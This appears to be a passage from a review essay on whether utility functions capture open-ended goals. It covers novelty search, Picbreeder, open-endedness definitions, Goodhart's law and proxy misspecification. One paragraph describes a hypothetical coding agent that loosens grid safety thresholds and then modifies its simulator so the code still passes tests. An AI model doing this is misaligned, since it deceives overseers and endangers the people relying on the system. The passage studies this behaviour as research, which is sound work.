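This is a well-defined function over histories, and it isn't trivial, since she can score badly on it. It also favors practical steps such as finishing a rough draft early, showing it to people who will teach her something, and putting off decisions that would be hard to reverse.

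This function is flawed because she can score highly by lowering her standards. Suppose that if she reads widely and listens to severe critics, she will write a better book but judge it strictly and give it 0.7. If she reads only bad books and spends her time with flatterers, she will write a worse book but give it 0.95, so the function scores this choice higher. The agents that used a delusion box to give themselves observations of success had the same fault.

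She could fix it by counting only standards that she reaches in a good way, for instance by learning more and facing honest criticism. That seems close to what most writers want. But the function would then depend on which changes of taste are improvements, and this is one of the things she learns by writing. Judging the book by her present standards would avoid the problem but would rule out any growth in taste.

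The function also gives her little help in writing the next page. To apply it in detail, she would have to predict what she will think good in two years, and if she could see exactly why she would prefer one version by then, she would probably prefer it now. The defender has shown that a utility function can describe her aim, but most of her work at her desk is figuring out $s_h$, which the formula takes as given.

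### Machines that select their own goals

AI researchers have tried to build agents that choose their own goals. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent that works on two levels. On the lower level, it has a goal, such as reaching a particular place in a maze, and gets a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. On the upper level, it chooses its next goal by maximising a function that Gershman calls a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state.

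He wants a function that leads the agent to master many goals instead of repeating one, and to move on quickly from those it has achieved. It should also be hard to cheat by declaring every state wonderful. His proposal is expected prediction error, the total by which the agent's results will exceed its expectations, with later surprises discounted. The errors along the way cancel out, which leaves

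$$U_g=V_g-\hat V_g,$$

where $V_g$ is the reward the agent will really obtain if it pursues goal $g$, and $\hat V_g$ is its current estimate of that reward.

Suppose an agent correctly estimates that one maze is worth 0.9 to it and that a second, which has no way through, is worth 0. A third is worth 0.6, but the agent expects only 0.2. The expected prediction errors are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the agent chooses the third maze. Once it has learned the route, its estimate rises to 0.6 and the maze no longer attracts it. Rating everything highly would not keep the agent satisfied for long either, because it would come to expect the high ratings, just as a novelist who praised all her own work would soon get no pleasure from the praise.

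The agent could still benefit from keeping its expectations low. To discourage this, Gershman also gives some weight to ordinary reward, which an agent loses if it learns slowly. Another difficulty is that the agent must predict which goals will turn out better than it predicts. If it could do this precisely, it could correct its estimates, so the method seems to need an estimate that lags behind what the agent can foresee. Gershman does assume that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the agent calculates its errors.

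He cites several psychological findings in support. People prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments add up to less. In a gambling experiment, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were. These results fit the idea that people value doing better than expected, but they are weaker evidence that people choose their goals this way, because the experimenters set the tasks.

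Gershman also points out that his two-level agent can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a single reward function if the description of the environment includes the agent's current goal and internal state. This is a mathematical version of the defender's claim that a larger utility function can always account for a change of goals. He thinks the advantage of two levels is computational, because an agent that has fixed a goal can plan in a much smaller space. The drawback is that the agent may persist with a bad goal, as people do.

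In the version he studies most closely, each goal is a state of the environment, so the agent chooses among goals available from the start. The novelist's goal of keeping the reader in doubt did not exist until she had a story it could apply to.

### How people invent goals

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people recruited online to make up new goals. The participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. Each had to invent a single-player game that used only what was in the room and included a scoring system. They could try the game and revise it, and the successful participants took about 44 minutes on average. The study produced 98 usable games.

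The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program. The program checks a record of what the player did and awards points, for example for every ball the player throws from the rug into the bin. Because the program can examine the order of events, it can express goals that a Markov reward cannot.

The games combined common parts with unusual ones. Of 126 distinct structures in the programs, the five most frequent made up almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People also used their knowledge of how objects behave, proposing games that involved throwing balls and stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

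Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. It learned to score programs on 89 features by comparing the human games with scrambled versions of them, and it searched for varied programs that scored well. A second group of 100 people rated human and machine-made games on seven five-point scales without knowing which were which. The ratings showed no significant difference on any scale between the human games and machine-made games of the same general type as some human game. Raters found machine-made games of a type that no participant had invented about 1.4 points less human-like and about 1 point less fun than the human games.

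The model was therefore good at new variations on familiar kinds of game, and noticeably worse at new kinds. Its own scoring may partly explain this, since the games it scored higher tended to get lower ratings for creativity. The raters did not agree with one another very well, so the lack of a significant difference is not strong evidence that the games were equally good.

This study gives some support to defenders of utility functions, because people invented goals freely and programs could score nearly all of them. But the instructions required a scoring system, and the researchers left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complicated to model. They also say it is not obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school. The related paper *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis,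 2024) criticises turning every goal directly into a reward function. The experiment is good evidence that people can produce a precise goal within an hour, but it did not examine goals that stay vague while people work on them.

Young children invent goals even when nobody is scoring them. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), 38 four- and five-year-olds had to fetch either a pencil or a box of stickers. Some pencils were in a cup within easy reach, and others hung high on the wall. The stickers were at the centre of a spiral path on the carpet, which children could follow or ignore. When an adult asked for help, 82% of the children took the easy way. When the adult suggested a game with the same target, 66% did something needlessly difficult, such as jumping for a high pencil or walking round the spiral. One child went round five times, at one point putting the stickers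 back to do another lap.

The children made their goals harder for themselves but then pursued them efficiently, which Chu and Schulz call conditional rationality. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral.

In another experiment, children could look for a ball in one drawer or in twelve, or for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or eight. Four- and five-year-olds usually started with the smaller set when they needed the object for something. When they were playing, 60% chose the larger set in the first version and 75% in a repetition. Most of those who chose the larger set knew that the smaller one would be easier. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set in both situations and did not reliably know which was easier.

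A utility function that gives points for each lap can describe a child on the spiral, but the child adopted that goal on the spot and might have chosen a different one a minute later. The evidence is limited because the adults had told the children to play and had supplied an inviting spiral. The difference between helping and playing was also not statistically reliable for the pencils alone, though it was clear for the stickers.

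Chu and Schulz doubt that a desire for information explains this behaviour, because searching twelve drawers is a slow way to find a ball. They suggest that people enjoy changing their own costs and rewards, and that doing so leads to ideas they would not otherwise have. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) develops this suggestion, arguing that even a foolish or unachievable goal contains structured information that helps people think, since they can test plans and hypotheses against it. The resulting ideas can remain useful after the goal is gone, and other people can use them for other purposes, much as visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, built on pictures that others had made.

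The wording of a goal can affect planning even when it makes little difference to what counts as success. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with that of cooking at home more. The two favour roughly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for because a person can begin with a single dish. Similarly, "keep the reader in doubt" gives the novelist something to try in the next scene, which "write a good novel" does not.

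The experiments with children recorded what they did, but did not test whether the harder games gave them better ideas afterwards, so the argument that invented goals are beneficial is still largely a hypothesis. There is more direct evidence that people value a goal once they have chosen it. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, reports that both children and adults stuck with their chosen goals when easier alternatives were available. This can make sense despite the extra effort. A novelist in the middle of a difficult book will always find the idea for an easier one attractive, but would never find out what the first book could have been by switching each time.

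## Searching without a fixed objective

Working towards a goal doesn't always bring it closer. A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the trap to illustrate deception, which occurs when a measure of progress leads a search into a dead end. The steps that would eventually reach the goal, which they call stepping stones, may score badly on that measure, so a search that keeps only improvements discards them.

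A designer can reward each stepping stone in turn only if they already know most of the solution. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the goal, the less measuring progress toward it helps. Someone who wants a slightly faster car can time each modification. An inventor in 1750 who wanted a computer would have learned little by rating inventions on how fast they could calculate, because early experiments with electricity would have scored zero.

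The same work offers evolution, technology, mathematics and art as indirect evidence, since none of them has a single fixed goal. This evidence is fairly weak because individual engineers and mathematicians often have fixed goals, and because nobody counts the aimless searches that found nothing.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards whatever differs from earlier discoveries. In their main experiment, they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The search repeats four steps:

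1. Run each network and describe its behaviour. In the maze, the description is the robot's position when time runs out.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from its nearest neighbours among the current behaviours and an archive of past ones.
3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Let the networks with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes.

The score of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$:

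$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 14 metres is 5 and 11 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 8, so it is much more likely to reproduce. But once the search has found robots that stop at 13, 14 and 15 metres, another that stops at 14 scores only 0.5.

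This search is more practical than trying every possible network, because many networks produce the same behaviour and the search doesn't favour variations on behaviours it has already found. Lehman and Stanley also used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the search has found the limited number of ways a two-legged robot can fall over, the robot has to take a step to do anything new.

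The experiment compared novelty search with two other ways of choosing which networks reproduce. One rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured by straight-line distance, and the other chose at random. Each method was run 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 network trials per run. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one the robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it.

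| What the search rewarded | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Medium maze: average trials needed | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for closeness in the hard maze as 4 rather than 3, but this doesn't change the comparison. Rewarding progress in that maze was no better than choosing at random.

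Further runs varied how the search described each robot's behaviour. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route instead of just the last one did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid and treating all positions in a square as the same behaviour made the search about three times slower, but it still usually succeeded. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal reduced the successes to 11 of 40, because robots in opposite corners of the maze could then count as identical.

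Novelty search also did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls. Robots could then do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Only 5 of 100 runs reached the goal, compared with 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Novelty search therefore depends on surroundings that limit what a robot can do, and on a description of behaviour that picks out useful differences.

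Distance along the corridors would have been a much better objective than straight-line distance, though only someone who knew the route could have calculated it. The experiment is good evidence that a sensible-looking objective can be useless, but its mazes were designed to be deceptive. Lehman and Stanley also got a similar result on a harder problem, where novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved to walk far.

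### Pictures bred without a target

The website Picbreeder let people breed images. Each image came from a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm combined and altered their networks to produce the next generation. Users could publish a result for others to continue from. Most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting images, often by changing their goal along the way. For example, a user whose image of an egg began to look like a teapot could start selecting for teapots instead.

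One of these images is a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical early on and then resembled a face, well before any looked like a skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, asked whether this history had left a trace in the network that draws it. They converted the network into a standard layered form, gave a copy random connection strengths, and trained the copy to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the error. After 100,000 adjustments, the two skulls looked identical.

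Kumar and colleagues then compared the insides of the networks by drawing each neuron's activity across the whole picture and by varying one connection at a time to see how the skull changed. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing single connections could open the mouth or make an eye wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing its connections distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. Varying one connection in the Picbreeder apple network swung the stem from side to side.

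They call the Picbreeder network's organisation "unified and factored" because it represents each regularity once and represents different features separately. They call the opposite "fractured and entangled". In their explanation, the Picbreeder skull inherited its symmetry from its ancestors, while the other network was trained directly on the final picture and learned the two sides separately.

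The comparison shows that two networks can produce the same output but differ greatly in how easily one can vary it. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because it covers three images, the judgements are mostly visual, and the searches differed in more than whether they had a target. In Picbreeder, people also chose the images, and the algorithm, NEAT, started with small networks and grew them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that NEAT may be part of the explanation. They cite an earlier paper, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a target was part of the cause.

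Two papers complicate this explanation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. One resulting image, a skull, changed fairly smoothly when connections in the network that produced it were varied, but no connection cleanly controlled the mouth or an eye, so human taste may have contributed something to the original result. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, though only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. If so, having a target does not by itself rule out good organisation.

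In a follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks to change one part of an image, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder networks had forgotten less than the trained ones in all four tasks that suited their organisation. When the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more.

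The four tasks used images made by varying the Picbreeder networks, which could have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore also tried two targets made with an image-editing program, a smaller nose and a different open mouth, and the Picbreeder skull network still forgot less. They admit that not every target they generated worked equally well. Both also worked on the 2025 study, so the result still needs independent confirmation.

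A utility function that scores only the finished picture must give the two skulls the same score. A designer who cared about what the network could draw next would need to score that too, and would have to know which future changes were worth making easy. Picbreeder's users never specified such a score or which changes should be easy.

### Whether novelty is just another objective

Novelty search does have an objective, since Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". But that objective does not specify any particular outcome. In the corridor, stopping at 14 metres scored 8 on one occasion and 0.5 on another, so no fixed list of scores for stopping places can reproduce the search's choices.

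A function of the whole history can reproduce novelty scores, since the history includes the archive. Novelty is therefore a history-dependent reward like those discussed earlier, and so is Schmidhuber's compression progress. Defenders of utility functions are right about this, but they still have to decide what the function should add up. Suppose a search starts at 0 metres and scores each discovery by its distance from the nearest place already found. If it finds 10 metres and then 5, the scores are 10 and 5, for a total of 15. If it finds 5 and then 10, both scores are 5, for a total of 10. Both searches found the same places, so it would be strange to say that the first did better.

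Critics of objectives can claim only that novelty search has no fixed target, since it does have an objective. Someone also has to choose what counts as a difference, and the runs that described robots by their distance from the goal show how much the results depend on that choice. Defenders of objectives can point to a function, but it doesn't measure which discoveries are worth having. In the maze, the experimenters used a separate check of whether a robot had reached the goal to decide which network to keep.

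Picbreeder is harder to describe with one utility function, because its users had different tastes and could change their minds. Each choice may have maximised some user's utility at that moment. A single function for the whole site could be fitted to the record afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict that an image of a skull would emerge.

### A definition of open-endedness

A search can produce endless novelty but nothing of interest, like a television showing static. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives a formal definition intended to exclude such cases. A system produces a sequence of artifacts of any kind, such as pictures or theories, and an observer tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the $T$-th artifact after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that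 observer if it meets two conditions.

Novelty means that something less predictable is always coming. For every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always helps. Whenever $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Television static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the odds for each pixel has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise may stay novel, but it fails the learnability condition, because watching earlier channels does not help the observer predict later ones. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from them, or for an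 alien who already knew everything about flight.

The conditions are easier to meet than they look, because a process can satisfy them without discovering anything. Suppose a woman tosses a coin every minute and takes one step forwards for heads and one step back for tails, while an observer treats her positions as the artifacts. The observer's best prediction of any future position is her current one, and the average squared error equals the number of tosses until then. After 10 tosses, the error is 10 for her 20th position and 20 for her 30th, so less predictable positions always lie ahead. After 15 tosses, the error for the 20th has fallen to 5, so a longer record improves the prediction. Her walk is therefore open-ended for this observer.

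Hughes and colleagues could reply that this observer has chosen a poor measure of error. In their account, the measure reflects what the observer finds worth learning, so someone who cares about aircraft would ignore the woman's position. This is a fair answer, but it makes the definition depend, through the choice of observer, on a judgement about what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues do require the observer to fix the measure beforehand, without knowing the system.

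The definition also allows a system to have a fixed goal. One of the main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It trained to win, and the artifacts are the strategies it produced along the way. These strategies surprised experts, who could improve by studying them. AlphaGo then found new strategies that beat the experts again. However, its discoveries were limited to Go.

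Another example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended and attribute the leveling off to the limits of the tasks and of the agent's neural network. They argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended.

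### Open search with a fixed test

Many newer systems combine an open search with a fixed test of quality. Quality-diversity algorithms, for example, sort candidates into niches by how they behave and keep the best one in each niche. A search for chair designs might have niches for different weights and numbers of legs. It would keep a mediocre three-legged chair that was the best in its niche, while a search for the single best chair would discard it. Later versions of that chair might lead to an excellent stool.

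POET, which Hughes and colleagues also discuss, evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that have to cross them. It periodically moves agents between courses. Some of these agents eventually cross courses that agents trained directly on those courses never manage, apparently because what they learned elsewhere prepared them. POET stops producing anything new when the agents can cross every kind of terrain that the program can generate.

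Other systems evolve computer programs by having a language model propose changes. FunSearch has produced new mathematical results this way, though only on specific problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve likewise scores each program with an evaluator that the user supplies. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of its earlier versions and scores them on programming tests. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that worse-performing versions of such self-modifying agents can later make breakthroughs possible. They add that researchers are now applying these agents to scientific discovery.

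These systems fit easily into the standard theory. The evaluator works as a utility function over finished programs, and the archive is a means of finding programs that score well. The systems support Lehman and Stanley's claim that it helps to keep candidates that do not look like progress, but not the stronger claim that the search can do without an objective. They work best where a program can check the result, such as a proof or a piece of code. A novelist could keep abandoned drafts and return to them for ideas, but she has no program that can judge which one has become a good book.

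### The argument from evolution

Biological evolution produced eyes, wings and brains without any evaluator of this kind. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution is goal-directed in a different way from reward maximisation. In their account, one process of adaptation improves organisms within a way of life, as an optimiser would, and another creates new ways of life. In the second process, organisms escape competition by moving into new niches, and they create niches for others by changing their surroundings. Anything that survives and reproduces can continue, even if it is far from the best.

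They do not dispute the theorem of Bowling and colleagues about when a reward function can express a goal, but argue that living things violate two of its axioms. Completeness fails because organisms in different niches cannot be ranked. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and there is no fact about which is better. On this view, an organism's ultimate goal is to keep itself and its lineage going, which is a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

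This argument seems to prove less than Hamidi and Deacon claim. The completeness axiom concerns an agent's preferences, and they accept that evolution is not an agent. A grasshopper could still rank its own options even if there is no ranking between grass and grasshoppers. A pass-or-fail standard also satisfies completeness, because a function that gives 1 to every history in which the lineage survives and 0 to the rest ranks every pair of histories, with many ties. To show that completeness fails, they would need cases where an organism has a preferential gap rather than indifference.

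Their argument about independence concerns an organism's more specific goals, such as finding food and staying at a safe temperature. Suppose an animal can forage all day, which brings 2 units of food with a 10% risk of death, or hide, which brings no food and carries no risk. It tries to get as much food as it can while keeping its average risk at or below 5%. Its best policy is to forage on half of the days, chosen at random. An agent that maximises expected reward never needs to randomise like this, because some definite choice is always at least as good. The animal's rule violates independence, as does the taxi's limit on average energy use.

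Animals may not follow such a rule. Hamidi and Deacon base it on the lethal limits of the body, but a lethal temperature limits what happens in each history, not an average over possible histories. A utility function can give a very low value to any history in which the animal overheats. The argument works only if animals keep their average risk under a limit rather than weighing danger against food.

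Hamidi and Deacon make a stronger point about where goals come from. An engineer chooses the reward for a standard reinforcement learner, and they write that adding rewards for curiosity would "merely replace one human-designed objective with another". An animal's drives come from evolution, but evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon therefore trace goals to the physics of self-maintenance, using a model in which two chemical processes each sustain the conditions the other needs. One process makes catalysts, and the other encloses them in a container. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting, regardless of what an observer wants from it.

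They also suggest that something like natural selection might occur among patterns of activity in the brain, so that a person could generate new goals within a lifetime. This would bring the argument much closer to the novelist, whose ideas compete and change as she writes. But they present this as a hypothesis, and they have not shown how their chemical model could start such a process in a brain. Even if the process does occur, a utility function might still be able to express each goal it produced, though it would leave out how the person came to have that goal.

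## Replacing a general goal with a measurable one

People often have to act on a goal that nobody can yet write as a utility function, and they usually do so by measuring something related. For example, a university that wants its students to understand biology takes several sensible steps to turn that goal into an exam.

| The goal becomes | Reason for the change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
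| Know the topics on the syllabus | All teachers have to cover the same material | The student's own questions, and whatever biologists discover later |
| Answer written questions on those topics | Examiners can't see understanding directly | Skill with a microscope, or noticing that an insect is behaving oddly |
| Answer them in three hours, for marks | Different examiners have to give similar results | Long investigations, and good answers that the marking scheme doesn't anticipate |
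| Score at least 60% on this year's paper | The university has to decide who passes | Which topics the student knows, and whether she will remember them next year |

The last step also lets a student pass with 90% in genetics and 30% in ecology, because the two average 60%. An exam mark is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of their actual goal. A student who scores 90% probably understands more biology than one who scores 30%, but students who know the exam is coming can raise their marks in ways that add little to their understanding.

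### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target. The same happens to AI benchmarks when developers train on data that includes the test questions or tune a model to the tastes of its raters. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which encourages them to split their findings into fragments.

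David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail like this, all of which can occur in schools. The student with the top mark was probably lucky as well as knowledgeable, so her mark overstates what she knows. Marks may track understanding well up to 80% but depend mostly on memorising the marking scheme above that. Students who own many textbooks may understand more only because keen students buy books, in which case handing out books would not help much. Students who know how examiners award marks can aim for marks instead of understanding.

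However, some proxies remain useful even when they are strongly optimized. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the goal and the error in the measure take extreme values. Choosing the students with the highest exam marks works well if most of those marks come from exceptional understanding. If most come from a leaked exam, the top scorers may understand no more than anyone else, and choosing them could even do harm if the students who bought the exam had learned least.

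### A proxy that omits something

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about several attributes of the world and must rely on a robot to change it. Her true utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ on the state of the world $s$ represents limited resources, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

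Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a student has 100 hours. She spends $a$ of them practising for the exam and $b$ on everything else that helps her understand biology, so $a+b=100$. The true value of her work is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, and the proxy counts only $a$.

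| $a$ (the proxy) | $b$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. The true value rises until the hours are evenly split, then falls, slowly at first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this pattern with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is how much an attribute adds to true utility per unit of resources:

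$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the example, the sensitivity of $a$ is $1/(2\sqrt a)$, and that of $b$ is $1/(2\sqrt b)$. At 20 hours of practice, these are about 0.11 and 0.06, so moving an hour to practice is worthwhile. At 50 hours they are equal. At 99 hours they are 0.05 and 0.5, and giving up the last hour of other study loses almost a whole point. A narrow objective is therefore useful while it directs effort to something neglected, but becomes harmful once it directs too much effort there.

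The damage here is limited because hours can't be negative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the robot makes things arbitrarily bad, whichever incomplete proxy it has. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Suppose $b$ can fall below zero, like a bank balance, and each unit below zero subtracts 1 from the true value. The robot can then reach $a=400$ by lowering $b$ to −300. This makes the true value 20 − 300 = −280, and the robot has no reason to stop there.

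The model assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. If each hour of exam practice also improved wider understanding as much as half an hour of other study, the true value would be $\sqrt a+\sqrt{100-a/2}$. This rises from 14.0 at 20 hours to 17.1 at 100, so the student could safely aim for the exam. Whether a proxy is dangerous therefore depends on how easily someone can raise it without doing the rest of the job, and that may change as they get better at it.

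Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But someone has to identify those attributes, and in the example the student would be stuck at 20 hours of practice because she has no spare time. The second is for a person to revise the proxy as the work goes on. In the example, the student rewards practice while $a$ is the more sensitive attribute and stops rewarding it at 50 hours. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than she can react, but she also has to know how much the unmeasured attribute currently matters.

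### How much a safe objective must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a fixed objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

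Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $v$. The threshold lies between what an agent would achieve by acting without any information, which is useless but harmless, and what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Let $q$ be slightly above the average value of the arbitrary goal, and let $p$ be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. To stay above the threshold on average, the proxy must contain at least

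$$\frac1p\left[v\log_2\frac vq+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer really wants. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

If $v=0.5$ and $q=0.001$, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because describing everything that happens to a piece of software might take terabytes, and a safe plan might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

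This estimate relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help the agent predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent. Someone who knows why one blackout is bad knows a lot about how bad other blackouts would be, so human values probably take much less information to specify than the formula implies. The estimate is still a good reason to doubt that a few metrics would be enough for a very capable agent.

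They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without information, provided the uninformed options are not all equally good. The student who stops at 50 hours is an example. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself, but they can't use the theorem to work out when to stop.

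### When people adopt the measure as their goal

A person who uses a proxy can notice that it has gone wrong only if she still cares about what it leaves out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose that concern through what he calls value capture. Someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she starts basing her decisions on that version instead. For example, a man might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about his step count instead, or a woman might join a social network to discuss ideas and end up writing whatever gets the most likes.

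The biology student might start revising for the exam to understand biology and end up wanting the mark instead. Goodhart's law describes a gap between a measure and a goal. Here there is no longer a gap, because the mark has become her goal. A utility function that counts only marks would then describe her preferences accurately, but this would not be evidence that it represents her original goal.

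Nguyen objects that the new goal is narrow, because institutions design their metrics to compare large numbers of people and so leave out whatever depends on one person's circumstances. He also objects that someone who adopts such a metric lets the institution decide what matters to her and stops adjusting her values in response to her own experience. He contrasts this with games, where players care intensely about points for an evening and then stop.

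Value capture can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind. A reasonable test seems to be whether the person has learned something that makes the new goal more worth having, though people can easily invent good reasons afterwards. The student who gave up general biology to study ants chose her narrower goal because of what she had learned about ants, while the student who now wants only marks may have learned no such thing. Value capture also limits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, which relies on a person to correct the proxy and assumes that her own values stay the same.

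### Whether a complete utility function is computable

Heylighen argues that choosing a better measure would not solve the problem. Even someone who listed 24 criteria for buying a product would have to score each option on all of them, decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and allow for criteria that interact. Sequences of events add far more outcomes to evaluate. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has $30^{60}$, or about $4\times10^{88}$, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer to a question, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has $10^{2000}$ possible versions. Heylighen follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in concluding that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the outcomes in an open world, and that a complete utility function for such a world is therefore impossible.

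These figures count the options but don't show that nobody can score them. A short rule can be a complete utility function over an enormous set of outcomes. The rules of chess, for example, assign a result to every finished game without anyone listing the games, and a program can apply them to any one game immediately.

Finding the best option is harder, but the number of options doesn't determine whether it can be done either. Suppose a student faces 300 yes-or-no decisions, each of which raises or lowers her total utility regardless of the others. The $2^{300}$ possible combinations, about $2\times10^{90}$, outnumber the chess sequences, but she can find the best one by making 300 simple choices. Heylighen could answer that real decisions interact. In his example, replacing wood with metal prevents termites but increases the risk of rust. Such interactions are a good reason to doubt that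 any machine could calculate the exact optimum in an open world.

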